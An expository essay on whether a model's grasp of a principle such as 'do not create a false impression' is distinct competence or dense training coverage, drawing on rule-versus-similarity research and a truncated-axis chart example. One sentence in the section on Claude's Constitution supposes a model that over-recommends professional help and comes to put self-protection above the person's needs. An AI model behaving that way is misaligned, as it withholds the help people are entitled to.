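# Whether learned understanding of a principle differs from sufficiently broad data coverage

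## The two views and the question between them

People and machine-learning systems both learn principles from cases. A principle is a general statement of what to do or avoid, together with the reason that makes it apply to a case. An example is "Do not create a false impression, because other people act on what they come to believe." Psychologists, philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what a learner has gained when it correctly applies a principle to a situation unlike any it has met. The coverage view holds that recognising why a principle applies is dense coverage of cases in a good representation space, meaning that the learner has met enough cases and represents similar ones close together. The distinct-competence view holds that it is a separate ability, made of parts that the learner can recombine, and that more cases alone do not amount to it.

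### A chart with no false numbers

Suppose a company wants its language model, a program that learns from text to produce text, to follow the principle "do not create a false impression". Its staff write many thousands of cases. In one, a car dealer tells a buyer that a car has never been in an accident, when it has been in two. In others, an applicant forges a diploma, or a landlord invents a letter from a former tenant. In every case, somebody states a falsehood or fabricates a document, and the model learns to refuse to help and to say what is wrong.

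Then a user asks for a bar chart showing that 98 percent of his firm's customers report that they are satisfied, against 96 percent of a competitor's. He wants the vertical axis to start at 95, which will make his bar three times as tall as the competitor's. Every figure is accurate and the axis is labeled, but a reader who glances at the chart will still think that one firm does far better than the other. The labels don't prevent this. *Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, 2021) found that cut axes misled people even right after an explanation of the technique, although the warning made the effect smaller.

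A cut axis is sometimes the right choice. For example, a chart of a patient's temperature that began at zero would hide a fever. So a model that only learned to object to cut axes would not have learned the principle.

### Training, testing and novelty

A language model contains a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts using examples, called training data. Developers usually train a model first on a huge body of general text and then on a smaller set chosen for a purpose, a stage called fine-tuning. The dealer and diploma cases are used in fine-tuning. They are demonstration data, which are training examples that show the desired behaviour, with or without the reasons for it. For instance, a demonstration without reasons pairs a request for the forged diploma with a refusal, and one with reasons adds that an employer will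 rely on a qualification the applicant does not have.

To check what a model has learned, developers use a held-out test, a set of examples that they keep out of training. If the staff write 10,000 cases of lies and forgeries and put 500 of them aside at random, each of the 500 will be new to the model, but they will all concern lies and forgeries. A high score shows that the model can handle more of the same. The chart is out-of-distribution, which means that it differs from the training data in a way that the training procedure did not sample. (For a real model this takes some supposing. The general text behind present-day models surely includes warnings about cut axes, and novelty has to be novelty relative to everything in training, not only to the fine-tuning set.)

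The diploma and the chart differ in their surface features, which are the wording, setting and other details that can change without affecting whether the principle applies. They share a deep structure, the relations that make the principle apply. In both cases, one person chooses what to present, and another forms a false belief from it that the presenter could foresee.

The model turns each input into a long list of numbers, which can be read as the coordinates of a point. These points lie in the model's representation space, where inputs that the model treats alike are close together. The chart's position depends on what the coordinates track. It lies near other charts, most of which are not deceptive, if the coordinates track the type of document, but near the forged diploma if they track what an audience will come to believe.

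Compositional generalization means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. A child who has seen red circles and blue squares understands "red square" the first time they hear it. The chart might be such a combination for a model that has learned how the height of a bar guides the eye and why false beliefs do harm, but whose training data never combined the two.

### What each side claims

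The coverage view holds that whenever a model correctly recognises that a principle applies to a new case, and why, it succeeds only because the case lies near enough to its training cases in a good representation space. On this view, a model that gets the chart right has parameters that summarise its past cases and a representation space in which the chart falls among them. A model's coverage is the set of inputs it can handle by relating them to inputs from its training. *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines coverage exactly for simple symbolic tasks. The view would be false if models reliably succeeded on cases outside their coverage.

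On the distinct-competence view, a model that gets the chart right has several abilities and can combine them. It can estimate what a reader will believe, compare that belief with the figures, and work out whether the presenter's choice produced the difference, even when its training included no similar case. This view would be false if success always rose and fell with similarity to training cases, and if having the separate abilities never helped a model with less similar cases.

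Someone who holds the distinct-competence view can accept that a learner may acquire the competence from cases, as children do. The view concerns what the learner ends up with, and it implies that a model could see a million lies and forgeries and still lack the competence. The defender of coverage relies heavily on the word "good" in "good representation space". If a good space is one that already encodes the deep structure, the two positions begin to look alike, and some argue that they are the same, since anyone can rewrite a rule as a measure of similarity.

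### Rules and remembered cases

Psychologists debated many of the same issues before large language models existed. In rule theories of the mind, people store general statements and apply them to particular instances. Linguists thought of grammar this way, and others extended the idea to arithmetic, everyday physics and social conventions. In exemplar theories, people store past instances with little processing and judge a new one by its similarity to them.

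Hahn and Chater (1998), in *Similarity and rules*, trace the contrast to how a learner matches a new item against what it has stored. Their example is a large, brown, furry animal that barks. A learner with the rule "if something barks and is furry, then it is a dog" checks only those two conditions and ignores the animal's size and colour. A learner with stored instances compares the whole animal with remembered animals and applies the label of the most similar one. Rule matching is all-or-nothing and compares a detailed item with a more abstract condition, while instance matching comes in degrees and compares equally detailed items. Similarly, behaviour is case-based if it depends on similar stored or trained cases, and rule-based if it applies a general condition regardless of which cases were nearby in training.

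Hahn and Chater point out that a learner can compare even highly abstract representations for similarity, so abstraction alone doesn't show whether it is using a rule. A model whose coordinates encode "the audience will believe something false" may still be working by similarity. They also distinguish following a rule from behaving in a way that a rule merely describes. Planets move as Newton's laws describe without representing those laws, whereas a motorist obeys traffic regulations because he knows them. A model that objects to every misleading chart in a test behaves as the principle requires, but it may or may not do so because it represents the principle.

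### Fodor and Pylyshyn on systematicity

The best-known defence of the idea that understanding consists of recombinable parts is Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They argued against the connectionists, who modelled the mind as a network of simple units whose connections change in strength with experience. Today's language models descend from such networks. Fodor and Pylyshyn objected that a network's responses depend on how often things have occurred together in its experience, not on how its representations are structured.

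Fodor and Pylyshyn ask the reader to imagine learning English by memorising an enormous phrase book. Because each line of the book stands alone, a learner might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. A native speaker who understands "John loves the girl", however, always understands "the girl loves John" too. Fodor and Pylyshyn call this property systematicity. To explain it, they suppose that the two thoughts contain the same parts in a different arrangement, with each part contributing the same meaning to both. A mind without such structure could be "punctate", able to think seventy-four unrelated thoughts and no others. They hold that no such minds exist, and they would bet that animals are systematic as well, so that a creature that can learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle can also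 learn to choose the reverse.

Principles seem to show the same pattern, at least in people. Anyone who sees why a seller should not mislead a buyer will also see why a buyer should not mislead a seller. But Fodor and Pylyshyn grant that vocabulary is learned item by item, as from a phrase book, since knowing the word "cat" doesn't help with "deciduous conifer". Part of what a model needs for the chart case looks like vocabulary in this respect. It has to know that readers judge bars by their height, which it could not learn from any number of forged diplomas. Someone who holds that understanding is a distinct competence can concede this and claim only that a model that knows the fact can combine it with the principle unaided.

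The 1988 argument is about explanation more than performance. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, restate it with a language of four sentences, which relate two things a and b by a relation R: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A speaker could get all four right from a list, but the list doesn't explain why every speaker has all four and not just three, whereas an analysis into two terms and a relation does. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) makes the same distinction, noting that for Fodor and Pylyshyn compositionality is a property of the system of representations and not only of behaviour. They could therefore allow that a neural network might implement a symbolic mind, as *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025) recounts.

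According to *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025), critics of Fodor and Pylyshyn have usually replied either that specialised networks can be more systematic than the two claimed, or that people are less systematic. If people also stumble over unfamiliar arrangements of familiar parts, then understanding of a principle, as a distinct competence, cannot be all or nothing even in people, and a few failures by a model would not show that the model lacks it.

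### Direct fit

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) make the strongest general case for the coverage side in *Direct-fit to nature*, a neuroscience paper. They argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by "direct fit", adjusting a vast number of parameters to a vast number of observations without modelling the rules that generated them. Such a learner handles a new case by interpolating among the past cases around it. The training cases span an interpolation zone, which contains endlessly many cases that were not in the training data. The method breaks down outside this region, in the extrapolation zone.

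Hasson and colleagues illustrate this with a small network of about 180,600 parameters, trained on 10,000 points from a sine wave, all between −5 and 5 on the horizontal axis. The network predicted new points in that range as well as the sine formula did. Between there and ±15, its predictions no longer followed the curve, while the formula, which has a single free parameter, remained accurate. This result favours rules, but they then change the example so that the points beyond ±5 follow an arbitrary path and the sine formula fails. The same kind of network, trained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicts new points there accurately. A rule helps a learner only where it holds. This applies to some extent to principles, because they have exceptions. A principle against creating false impressions, for example, has exceptions for stage magicians and poker players, who create them without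 wronging anyone.

Their example of face recognition shows what a good representation space contributes. The network FaceNet converts a picture made up of 145,200 numbers into a point with 128 coordinates. Training moves pictures of the same person closer together and pictures of different people further apart. After training on 200 million pictures of 8 million people, FaceNet could tell apart people who were not in the training set. Hasson and colleagues count this as interpolation because the training set spans the ways faces vary, and they expect the same network to do poorly on East Asian faces if it is trained only on Western ones. A defender of the coverage view can treat the chart the same way, as a new example that falls within the range of ways people mislead one another.

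But direct fit has conditions. The world must have a stable structure, the learner must sample it densely and widely, the internal encoding must have many dimensions, the training objective must be the right one, and something must keep the learner from fitting noise. For principles, the sampling and the objective are the conditions in doubt. Whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, and training on that question forces a network to discount lighting and hairstyle. A training set of lies and forgeries does not force a model to discount incidental features in this way, because a model that sorts the cases by "contains a falsehood" gets a perfect score on them and still accepts the chart, which contains no falsehood.

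The coverage view of principles goes further than the theory that best supports it, because Hasson and colleagues do not claim that direct fit explains the whole mind. They write that human thought at its best offers "the type of understanding needed to extrapolate to qualitatively novel situations", which direct-fit models lack. They add that nobody yet knows how far these human abilities go beyond quick and automatic fitting, and that the abilities can grow only from such fitting.

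### Why developers need an answer

Developers cannot list in advance every situation a model will meet, so they must decide what to do when it gets one wrong, as with the chart. If the coverage view is right, they should add more cases, such as charts with cut axes, cropped photographs and quotations out of context. Each batch closes a gap, but gaps that nobody has noticed stay open, so the useful skill is finding them. If the distinct-competence view is right, a batch of charts mostly teaches the model about charts, and developers should instead look for the missing ability, perhaps predicting what a reader will believe, and teach that.

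*Claude's Constitution*, which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, contrasts clear rules with good judgment. Rules are predictable and make violations easy to spot, but they often fail to anticipate a situation. Judgment can adapt to new situations but is less predictable. Anthropic generally prefers judgment, though it keeps a small set of firm constraints and tries to explain the rules it imposes, partly because it believes that judgment with a few well-understood rules tends to generalize better than unexplained constraints. Anthropic suggests, for example, that a model that learned always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not serve the person, might come to treat protecting itself as more important than meeting that person's needs.

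That is a belief about which training works and does not commit the company to either view. An explanation is also text. It may give a model a part it can reuse on the chart, or it may only link the diploma, the car and the chart in the representation space, so that the same number of cases covers a wider range of situations.

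## Whether any rule can be redescribed as similarity

A model's reusable parts differ from links in its representation space only if applying a rule differs from judging by similarity. Hahn and Chater reject the argument that rules and similarity are the same because each notion is so general that it can imitate the other, which they call the mimicry argument. If it were sound, every experimental result would fit both the coverage view and the distinct-competence view.

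### The mimicry argument

The argument begins by treating a rule R as a function, which is anything that assigns one output to each input. For example, R might take a situation and return either "misleading" or "honest". For any such rule, one can define a distance D between two inputs x and y:

D(x, y) = 0 if R(x) = R(y)

D(x, y) = 1 otherwise

Suppose a learner stores one case for each verdict, perhaps the forged diploma for "misleading" and a truthful reference for "honest". It judges a new situation by copying the verdict of the nearest stored case, which computer scientists call nearest-neighbour matching. If R returns "misleading" for the chart whose axis starts at 95, the chart is at distance 0 from the diploma and distance 1 from the reference, so the learner copies "misleading". The same holds for every other input, so the learner gives the same answers as someone who follows R,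 even though it only compares cases.

D has most of the properties of a distance. It is the same in both directions, and going through a third case never gives a shorter total. But the learner needed only two stored cases, while the company that wanted an honest model wrote many thousands. Two are enough because nobody can calculate D without first applying R, so the measure of distance already contains the principle.

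The phrase "good representation space" can hide the principle in the same way. Suppose a defender of the coverage view says that a model objected to the chart because the chart lies near the diploma in a good space. He calls the space good because it keeps misleading situations together and honest ones apart. His evidence that the chart is among the misleading ones in this space is that the model objected to it. If the model had drawn the chart without comment, he would have concluded that its space was not good enough, so nothing the model did could have counted against his explanation.

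Similarity can also be redescribed as a rule, since "find the most similar stored case and copy its label" is itself a rule. Hahn and Chater give a more realistic example, in which an imaginary animal is a "builder" if it has at least two of three features: long legs, an angular body and spots. One learner could apply this rule directly. Another could picture a typical builder with all three features and accept any animal that resembles it closely enough. A very simple network could add up three inputs and respond when the total passes a threshold. All three would sort every animal identically.

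### Strict and partial matching

Hahn and Chater base their answer on a contrast between rule matching and instance matching. The form of the stored information does not determine which one a learner is using. Someone who knows that monkeys like bananas can apply this as a rule to a new monkey, or can reason by similarity that gorillas probably like bananas too. Rules and instances differ in how complete the match is and how abstract the stored item is. Combining these two differences gives four kinds of matching, which the table illustrates with cases of deception.

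| | Stored item as detailed as the new case | Stored item more abstract than the new case |
|---|---|---|
| Match must be complete | A memory bank, which recognises only exact repeats | A rule, such as "the audience will foreseeably believe something false" |
| Match can be partial | Similarity to past cases, such as the forged diploma | A list of features typical of deception, of which a case needs only some |

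On this account, D does not measure similarity and belongs with the rules in the table. Hahn and Chater suggest that people's intuitions about similarity are that it depends on shared properties, comes in degrees, and is greatest between identical items. D depends on a single property, the verdict, and has only two values. It also puts the chart and the diploma as close together as two copies of the same diploma.

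They respond differently to the reverse claim, that judging by similarity can be redescribed as following a rule. A system that judges by similarity need not contain any statement of how it does so. If it does contain one, it is in a sense applying a rule, but one so general that calling the system "rule-based" doesn't help us understand how it treats cases.

The distinction between the motorist and the planets also applies to similarity. Behaviour is based on similarity only if stored representations actually cause it. Similar rocks make similar splashes in water, but not because the water compares them with stored representations of earlier rocks.

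Hahn and Chater therefore conclude that standard back-propagation networks neither follow rules nor judge by similarity. Training adjusts the parameters of such a network by tracing each error back through its layers, and developers train today's language models in this way. The network does not keep its past inputs, so it cannot compare a new input with them. Activity flows through its parameters without any matching. Similar inputs tend to produce similar outputs, just as similar rocks make similar splashes, without any comparison taking place. So a defender of the coverage view has to claim that a language model's response to the chart depends on which cases were in its training, not that the model looks up the diploma.

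Later work on networks that sort inputs into classes found something closer to similarity. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (2020) reports that, as training went on, the last-layer coordinates of training examples from the same class drew together. The network's classifications of test examples also increasingly matched those made by picking the class with the nearest average position. *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes the limit, in which the spread within each class shrinks towards zero relative to the distance between the class averages. If a network sorted situations into "misleading" and "honest", its training cases would end up almost on two points, which is nearly what D prescribes.

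Unlike D, which places every possible input by applying R, the network learned only from the verdicts on its training cases and must calculate the chart's position from the chart itself. It could wrongly place the chart among the honest cases, so a claim about where the network places things can be wrong, while a claim about D cannot. Even so, the final comparison with two averages is trivial in such a space. We still need to explain how the earlier layers brought the chart to the right place, and they might have done so by computing what a reader would believe.

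### What experiments on people can settle

If rule-based and similarity-based processes differ, experiments might tell them apart. Hahn and Chater reviewed the methods psychologists had used to do this and found none that settles the question alone. Almost all of a similarity theory's predictions depend on which similarities people perceive, and almost all of a rule theory's on which rule they use. Experimenters have to guess at both, and infinitely many rules fit any finite set of cases.

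One common test for rule use compares how people perform on old and new items. People who judge by remembered instances should treat old items differently from new ones, while a rule applies to both alike, so some psychologists have defined rule use as equal performance on both. But people may store instances in a form so abstract that old and new items look the same. They may also recognise old items from a memory they don't use to classify them, so good recognition is only weak evidence that they classify by remembered instances. Hahn and Chater find it more convincing when a single similarity model predicts both recognition and classification in detail, which is hard to achieve.

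Other experiments use critical instances, items that satisfy the rule for one category but look more like members of another. The misleading chart is one, since it resembles thousands of honest charts. If people go by the resemblance, they are not using the experimenter's rule, but a network that stores no instances might respond the same way. If they ignore the resemblance, they may still be comparing the item with a typical member of the category instead of with particular instances. Several experiments have found both effects at once.

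Hahn and Chater discuss an unpublished priming study in which people reasoned about conditional statements that expressed a permission or an obligation. Practice with one kind helped with later statements of the same kind, even in different words. This could happen if people applied a rule, but also if they stored each statement as an instance with a label such as "permission", so the experiment shows only that people represent something abstract, not whether they use a rule.

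Experimenters can also ask people how they decided. Verbal reports are useful when they fit the other measurements, but people sometimes report rules they did not follow. Experimenters need to check in the same way a language model's statement that it refused to draw the chart because the chart would mislead readers.

Hahn and Chater give more weight to extrapolation. Suppose people learn to hold down a button longer for larger shapes. When shown a shape larger than any in training, they hold the button longer than they ever have. A learner that copied the nearest remembered case would stop at the longest press it had learned. The longer press is strong evidence against matching to instances, but it doesn't establish a rule, because a network with one input and one output can also extrapolate this way.

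Transfer to new materials is less decisive. In experiments on artificial grammars, people memorise letter strings that follow hidden rules, then judge whether strings written in different letters follow the same rules. They do slightly better than chance. They may have learned the rules, or they may be comparing instances, for example by noticing that BMMK has the same pattern as VXXT.

Hahn and Chater think several such results pointing the same way could still be persuasive. Two processes that give identical answers can also differ in how they learn, how easily they change and how they cope with noise. A system of rules can take in a general statement at once, but it has difficulty learning from experience, because many different changes to the rules would fit each new fact. A system of stored instances has the opposite problem. Anthropic is trying to teach by general statement when it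 explains its rules to a model.

Hahn and Chater also report that the number of stored cases nearest-neighbour matching needs for a given accuracy grows exponentially with the number of irrelevant features, which bears directly on the coverage view. If the company's model gave as much weight to the currency, the font and the customer's name as to what a reader will believe, no realistic number of cases would be enough. A system that relies on similarity therefore needs a way to pick out the relevant features, and those that Hahn and Chater surveyed usually used a large body of background knowledge. They conclude that a mind could not work by rules alone or by similarity alone, and that it probably combines the two within a single task, as law combines statute and precedent.

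### Tenenbaum's single process

In *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning*, Tenenbaum (1999) goes further and treats rules and similarity as two ends of one continuum. He asked eight people to imagine a computer program that accepts some numbers up to 100 and rejects the rest. He showed them one or more numbers that the program accepted and asked how likely it was to accept each of 30 other numbers.

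After seeing only the number 16, people gave most numbers fairly similar ratings, with slightly higher ones for numbers that resembled it, such as 8 and 17. After seeing 16, 8, 2 and 64, they rated powers of two near 1 and everything else near 0, as if they had found a rule. After seeing 16, 23, 19 and 20, they gave gradually lower ratings to numbers further outside that range, which looks like judgment by similarity.

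Tenenbaum reproduced all three patterns with one calculation. His model considers 5,083 hypotheses, each of which is a set of numbers that the program might accept. Some are mathematical, such as the even numbers or the powers of two, and the rest are intervals, such as 16 to 23. The model assumes that the examples are a random sample from the true set. A set h with |h| members therefore gives any particular n examples a probability of 1/|h|ⁿ if it contains them all, and 0 otherwise. Among sets that contain all the examples, smaller ones give them a higher probability, and the ratio grows with each example. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle.

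There are six powers of two from 2 to 64 and fifty even numbers up to 100. The number 16 therefore has a probability of 1/6 under "powers of two" and 1/50 under "even numbers", a ratio of about 8 to 1. The four numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 have probabilities of 1/6⁴ and 1/50⁴, a ratio of about 4,800 to 1. The model starts with equal probabilities for both hypotheses, so these ratios are also the odds in favor of "powers of two" given the numbers.

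To judge a new number, the model averages the predictions of all its hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities. If the only hypotheses were "even numbers" and "powers of two", the chance that the program accepts 10, which is even but not a power of two, would be about 11 percent after the single example and about 1 in 4,800 after all four. The same procedure thus produces a graded judgment after one example and what looks like a strict rule after four. When the examples are 16, 23, 19 and 20, the interval from 16 to 23 has eight members and the interval from 15 to 24 has ten, so the four examples favour the smaller interval by only (10/8)⁴, or about 2.4 to 1. Many overlapping intervals remain plausible, and averaging them makes the probability of acceptance fall gradually as numbers get further from the examples.

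Tenenbaum's model accounted for 91 percent of the variation in people's ratings. Without the size principle, it becomes a pure similarity model, which accounted for 74 percent. A pure rule model, which keeps the size principle but uses only the single best hypothesis, accounted for 47 percent. Tenenbaum did not conclude that the distinction between rules and similarity is useless. His theory describes what the mind calculates, and he suggested that separate brain circuits, some more rule-like and some more similarity-like, might carry out the calculation.

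Bazigaran and Sohn (2025), in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*, tested language models on the same game. They compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT-o1-mini for 255 sets of examples with existing human answers. People's answers were closer to the Bayesian model's than the language model's were. The language model leaned more towards mathematical rules, showed little of the gradual slope and, given a single number, rarely accepted any other. One would expect the opposite if networks generalised only by similarity. But these results show only that a rule describes the language model's answers well, and all the models tested date from 2024.

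Applied to principles, the size principle gives a warning about training data. Suppose a learner is choosing between "states a falsehood or fabricates a document" and "gives people a false belief that one could foresee", and suppose that the narrower description fits half of the situations that the broader one fits. Every further lie or forgery then doubles the odds in favour of the narrower description. After ten cases they are 1,024 to 1, and the learner is almost certain that the chart is acceptable. One misleading chart among the examples would rule the narrower description out. (A learner who knew that the staff had chosen only lies and forgeries would not treat them as a random sample, and would not reason this way.)

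The broader description helps only if it is already among the learner's hypotheses. Tenenbaum put "powers of two" into his model himself. Lepori, Johnston and colleagues (2026), in *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models*, object that Bayesian accounts in general don't explain where the hypotheses come from, because researchers either list the relevant ones or write a grammar that generates them. So Tenenbaum unites rules and similarity in the last step, when the learner weighs its hypotheses, but leaves open whether the learner built the right hypothesis from recombinable parts or already had it from past cases.

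### Counting features

Some psychologists have tried to treat rules as a kind of similarity. They propose that a judgment counts as a rule when it depends on a few of an object's relevant properties, and as overall similarity when it depends on most of them about equally. On this view, deciding that something is red is close to applying a rule, while deciding that it is a telephone is closer to judging overall similarity. This would explain why rules feel more certain, since each extra property is another possible source of doubt.

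Critics reply that this turns a piece of evidence for rules into the definition of a rule. Two people might study the letter string MSSX and then judge MSSSX. One counts the letters that must change to turn one string into the other, while the other checks whether a grammar allows the new string. Both examine every letter, so counting the properties each person uses cannot distinguish them, although they are doing different things. Defenders answer that more judgments would distinguish them, because a string such as MSSSSSSX still fits the grammar but is much less like the original. But then whether the first judgment counts as rule-based depends on which strings come later, even if the person does exactly the same thing each time.

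The proposal also fits principles badly. Whether the chart creates a false impression depends on the figures, the axis, the reader and what the user could foresee. Someone who checked all of these against the principle would be using many properties, so under the proposal they would count as judging by similarity.

### What would make the coverage view testable

Lepori and colleagues show how a claim about similarity can avoid being empty. They gave five small language models lists of four words belonging to one concept, such as sports. For each list, they measured how the first three words changed the model's representation of the fourth. They then tried to predict this change from the average of the words' initial coordinates.

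Lepori and colleagues proposed that the model always stretches the same directions, the ones that usually matter when finding what things have in common. They fitted this stretching on all the concepts but one and used it to predict the changes for the concept they had left out. It predicted them reliably better than rotating the average did, which would have been sufficient if the initial space were already good enough. In the overall comparison, it also matched or slightly beat a very flexible formula, the only kind that would work if the model needed a new space for every list.

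The proposal was testable, and it did not hold for every model. It improved predictions of which words the models would produce next in three of the five models, made no difference in one and did worse in another. The concepts were also mostly familiar. Lepori and colleagues acknowledge that their account cannot produce a truly new concept, only combinations of features that the words' representations already contain.

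Defenders of the distinct-competence view can also make an empty claim, by reading the parts they are looking for into a network. Researchers often test whether a network carries out an algorithm by mapping its internal activity onto the algorithm's steps, then altering that activity and checking whether the output changes as the algorithm requires. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. They found maps that scored 100 percent on a language task even for models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Restricting the maps in advance, for example to linear ones, removes the problem. Anyone who claims that a model estimates a reader's belief and compares it with the figures must therefore specify beforehand what kind of map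 would count as evidence of those steps.

Defenders of the coverage view must above all fix the space independently of the verdicts they want to explain. They could take the coordinates from the model before anyone asks it about the chart, and use a distance measure they had already fitted on other principles. The distance must also come in degrees, and the model's accuracy must fall as the distance grows. A measure that has only two values and always agrees with the model's answers is the same as D.

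The training cases must also contribute causally to the model's response. Retraining the model without the cases nearest to the chart should worsen its response to the chart more than removing the same number of distant cases. Experiments that withhold particular combinations of features from training use the same idea. A defender who accepts these conditions can no longer count every success as coverage by definition. If the model objects to the chart even though the chart lies far from every deception in its training, the defender has to accept that result and cannot redefine the space to make them close.

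## What coverage is, stated exactly

A testable definition of coverage cannot depend on the model's answers, but several obvious definitions that meet this condition still fail.

### Counting cases and measuring distance

Coverage depends on the variety of training cases, not only their number. The company could write ten times as many lies and forgeries without including anything like the misleading chart. In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) varied the amount of image data separately from the variety of concepts and combinations in it. Vision models' ability to handle new combinations depended on the variety and not merely on the amount. Training on more combinations also led the models to represent each concept as a separate component that could be added to others. So wider coverage can itself produce something like recombinable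 parts.

Nearness in the raw input doesn't define coverage either. "The car has been in an accident" and "the car has never been in an accident" differ by one word, but one may be true and the other a lie. The request for a forged diploma and the request for the chart share almost no words, though the same principle applies to both.

Under a more geometric definition, a new case is covered if it lies inside the convex hull of the training data. For points on a sheet of paper, the hull is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) defines interpolation this way and argues that it almost never happens when the data have more than about 100 dimensions. The paper cites a theorem about points drawn at random from a ball in d dimensions. As d grows, the probability that a new point falls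 inside the hull of N earlier ones approaches 1 if N is above 2^(d/2)/d, and 0 if N is below it. For 100 dimensions, that threshold is about 11 trillion points.

A learned representation space did not change the result much. Balestriero and colleagues passed images through a network already trained on photographs, which gave each image 512 coordinates. When they kept 30 of these at random, 14 percent of test images of handwritten digits fell inside the hull of the training images, and at most 1 percent did so in two collections of photographs. When they kept only 10, at least 90 percent of the test images in each collection fell inside. The share inside the hull therefore depends heavily on how many coordinates are kept. Since networks classify such images well, Balestriero and colleagues conclude that lying inside the hull doesn't indicate whether a network will succeed.

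Bonnasse-Gahot (2022), in *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, replied that fewer coordinates are needed than it appears. He compressed the 128 numbers in a small image classifier's last hidden layer to eight, and sometimes four, without hurting its accuracy. In this smaller space, nearly all test images were inside the hull. But in a 16-dimensional version, where about half were inside, an image's distance from the training images generally predicted errors better than whether it was inside the hull. This supports the coverage view for simple image classifiers. However, the view still requires a way to measure distance, and it is hard to say how far apart a diploma and a chart are.

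### Safe substitutions

Chang and colleagues define coverage by which parts of an input the training data show to be interchangeable, rather than by distance. Their definition assumes that each input is a sequence of a fixed number of tokens, which are symbols from a finite list, and has exactly one correct output. A fragment consists of the tokens at some chosen positions, and the remaining tokens are its context.

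Two fragments at the same positions are functionally k-equivalent in a set of observed inputs if they meet two conditions:

- Both fragments appear in the data with at least k of the same contexts.
- In every context that they share in the data, they lead to the same output.

The number k measures the strength of the evidence. When k is 1, a single shared context is enough, and larger values require more agreement.

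The next step is to build a substitution graph with a point for every possible input, observed or not. A line joins two inputs if replacing a fragment of one with a functionally k-equivalent fragment produces the other. The k-coverage of the data is the set of all inputs reachable from some observed input along these lines, in any number of steps. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalization by such substitutions, so a learner that only matches patterns cannot be reliable outside the k-coverage.

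Under this definition, coverage depends on the data and on k, not on any model, so it avoids the circularity of a "good" representation space. Chang and colleagues provide an algorithm that computes it. *The Coverage Principle* (2025), a paper on how a model's first stage of training prepares it for later stages, uses "coverage" in a different sense.

### A two-step example

Suppose a hidden procedure takes three tokens. It turns the first two into an intermediate token, which the learner never sees, and combines that token with the third to give the output. The learner has observed four inputs.

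| Input | Output | Status |
|---|---|---|
| a b e | p | Observed |
| c d e | p | Observed |
| a b f | q | Observed |
| g h j | r | Observed |
| c d f | ? | Unseen, covered when k = 1 |
| g h f | ? | Unseen, not covered |

The fragments "a b" and "c d" both lead to p in the context e, so they are functionally 1-equivalent. The learner can therefore replace "a b" with "c d" in the third row and predict q for "c d f". It cannot predict the output for "g h f" this way, because "g h" has never appeared in the same context as another pair. This is true even if the hidden procedure turns "g h" and "a b" into the same intermediate token.

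Adding the observation that "g h e" gives p would connect "g h" to both other pairs and bring "g h f", "a b j" and "c d j" into coverage. But if k were 2, even "c d f" would be outside coverage, because "a b" and "c d" share only one context.

Moral situations can illustrate the same pattern, though Chang and colleagues did not test any. Here "a b" stands for a forged diploma shown to someone who cannot check it, and "c d" for the chart with the cut axis shown to someone who only glances at it. In context e, the audience will base a decision on what it sees, and both are wrong. In context f, the audience is taking a course on spotting deception and expects fakes, and the diploma is acceptable. A learner can infer that the chart is acceptable in the course too. Finally, "g h" stands for a cropped photograph shown to someone who cannot tell what is missing. The learner has only met it in a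 newspaper, where it was wrong. The photograph in the course is therefore outside coverage, although anyone who understands why deception is wrong would see at once that it is acceptable there.

The illustration also shows that unrelated fragments will often agree by accident when there are only two possible verdicts, which is a weakness. A forged diploma and a stolen wallet, for example, are both wrong when the victim stands to lose by them. A learner that took this single agreement as proof that the two are interchangeable would conclude that it is acceptable to steal wallets from students on the course. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that a confident prediction inside coverage need not be correct in general. A larger k would help, as would an output that gave the reason along with the verdict.

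### Tests on random lookup tables

Chang and colleagues tested the definition on tasks in which little besides substitution could help. The two-step task used 50 tokens and two lookup tables, each of which assigned a random token to every one of the 2,500 possible pairs. The first table mapped the first two tokens of an input to an intermediate token, and the second mapped that token and the input's third token to the output. Because the tables were random, a model could not exploit arithmetic or similarity of meaning. The researchers kept 30 percent of each table's entries out of training and drew the training inputs from the roughly 61,000 that used only the remaining entries.

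The researchers trained GPT-2 models from scratch, so the models had learned only from the experiment's data. One set of 2,000 test inputs combined entries from the training data in new ways. Each input in a control set of 2,000 required at least one entry that had never occurred in training.

With 5,000 training inputs, every input in the first test set was already covered at k = 1, but this was not enough for the models in practice. In a run with 10,000 training inputs, Chang and colleagues grouped the test inputs by the highest k at which each was covered, and tracked the model's accuracy over 50,000 passes through the training data. Accuracy rose much sooner for inputs with a high k, and inputs with a low k still lagged after long training. On the control set, accuracy stayed at about 1 in 50, the rate expected from guessing, throughout training.

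The result on the control set shows that the researchers had removed other routes to the answer, but it doesn't show that networks can never go beyond coverage. Nobody can work out a random table entry they have never seen, so a person who understood the task perfectly would also score 1 in 50.

The rise with k is better evidence for the coverage view, but an ideal reasoner would show some of that rise too. In a random table, two pairs have a 1 in 50 chance of leading to the same intermediate token. If they lead to different ones, they still have a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same output in any one context. Agreement in one context therefore makes it about as likely as not that the pairs are interchangeable, so some reluctance to act on one shared context is sensible. Agreement in two contexts raises the probability to about 98 percent.

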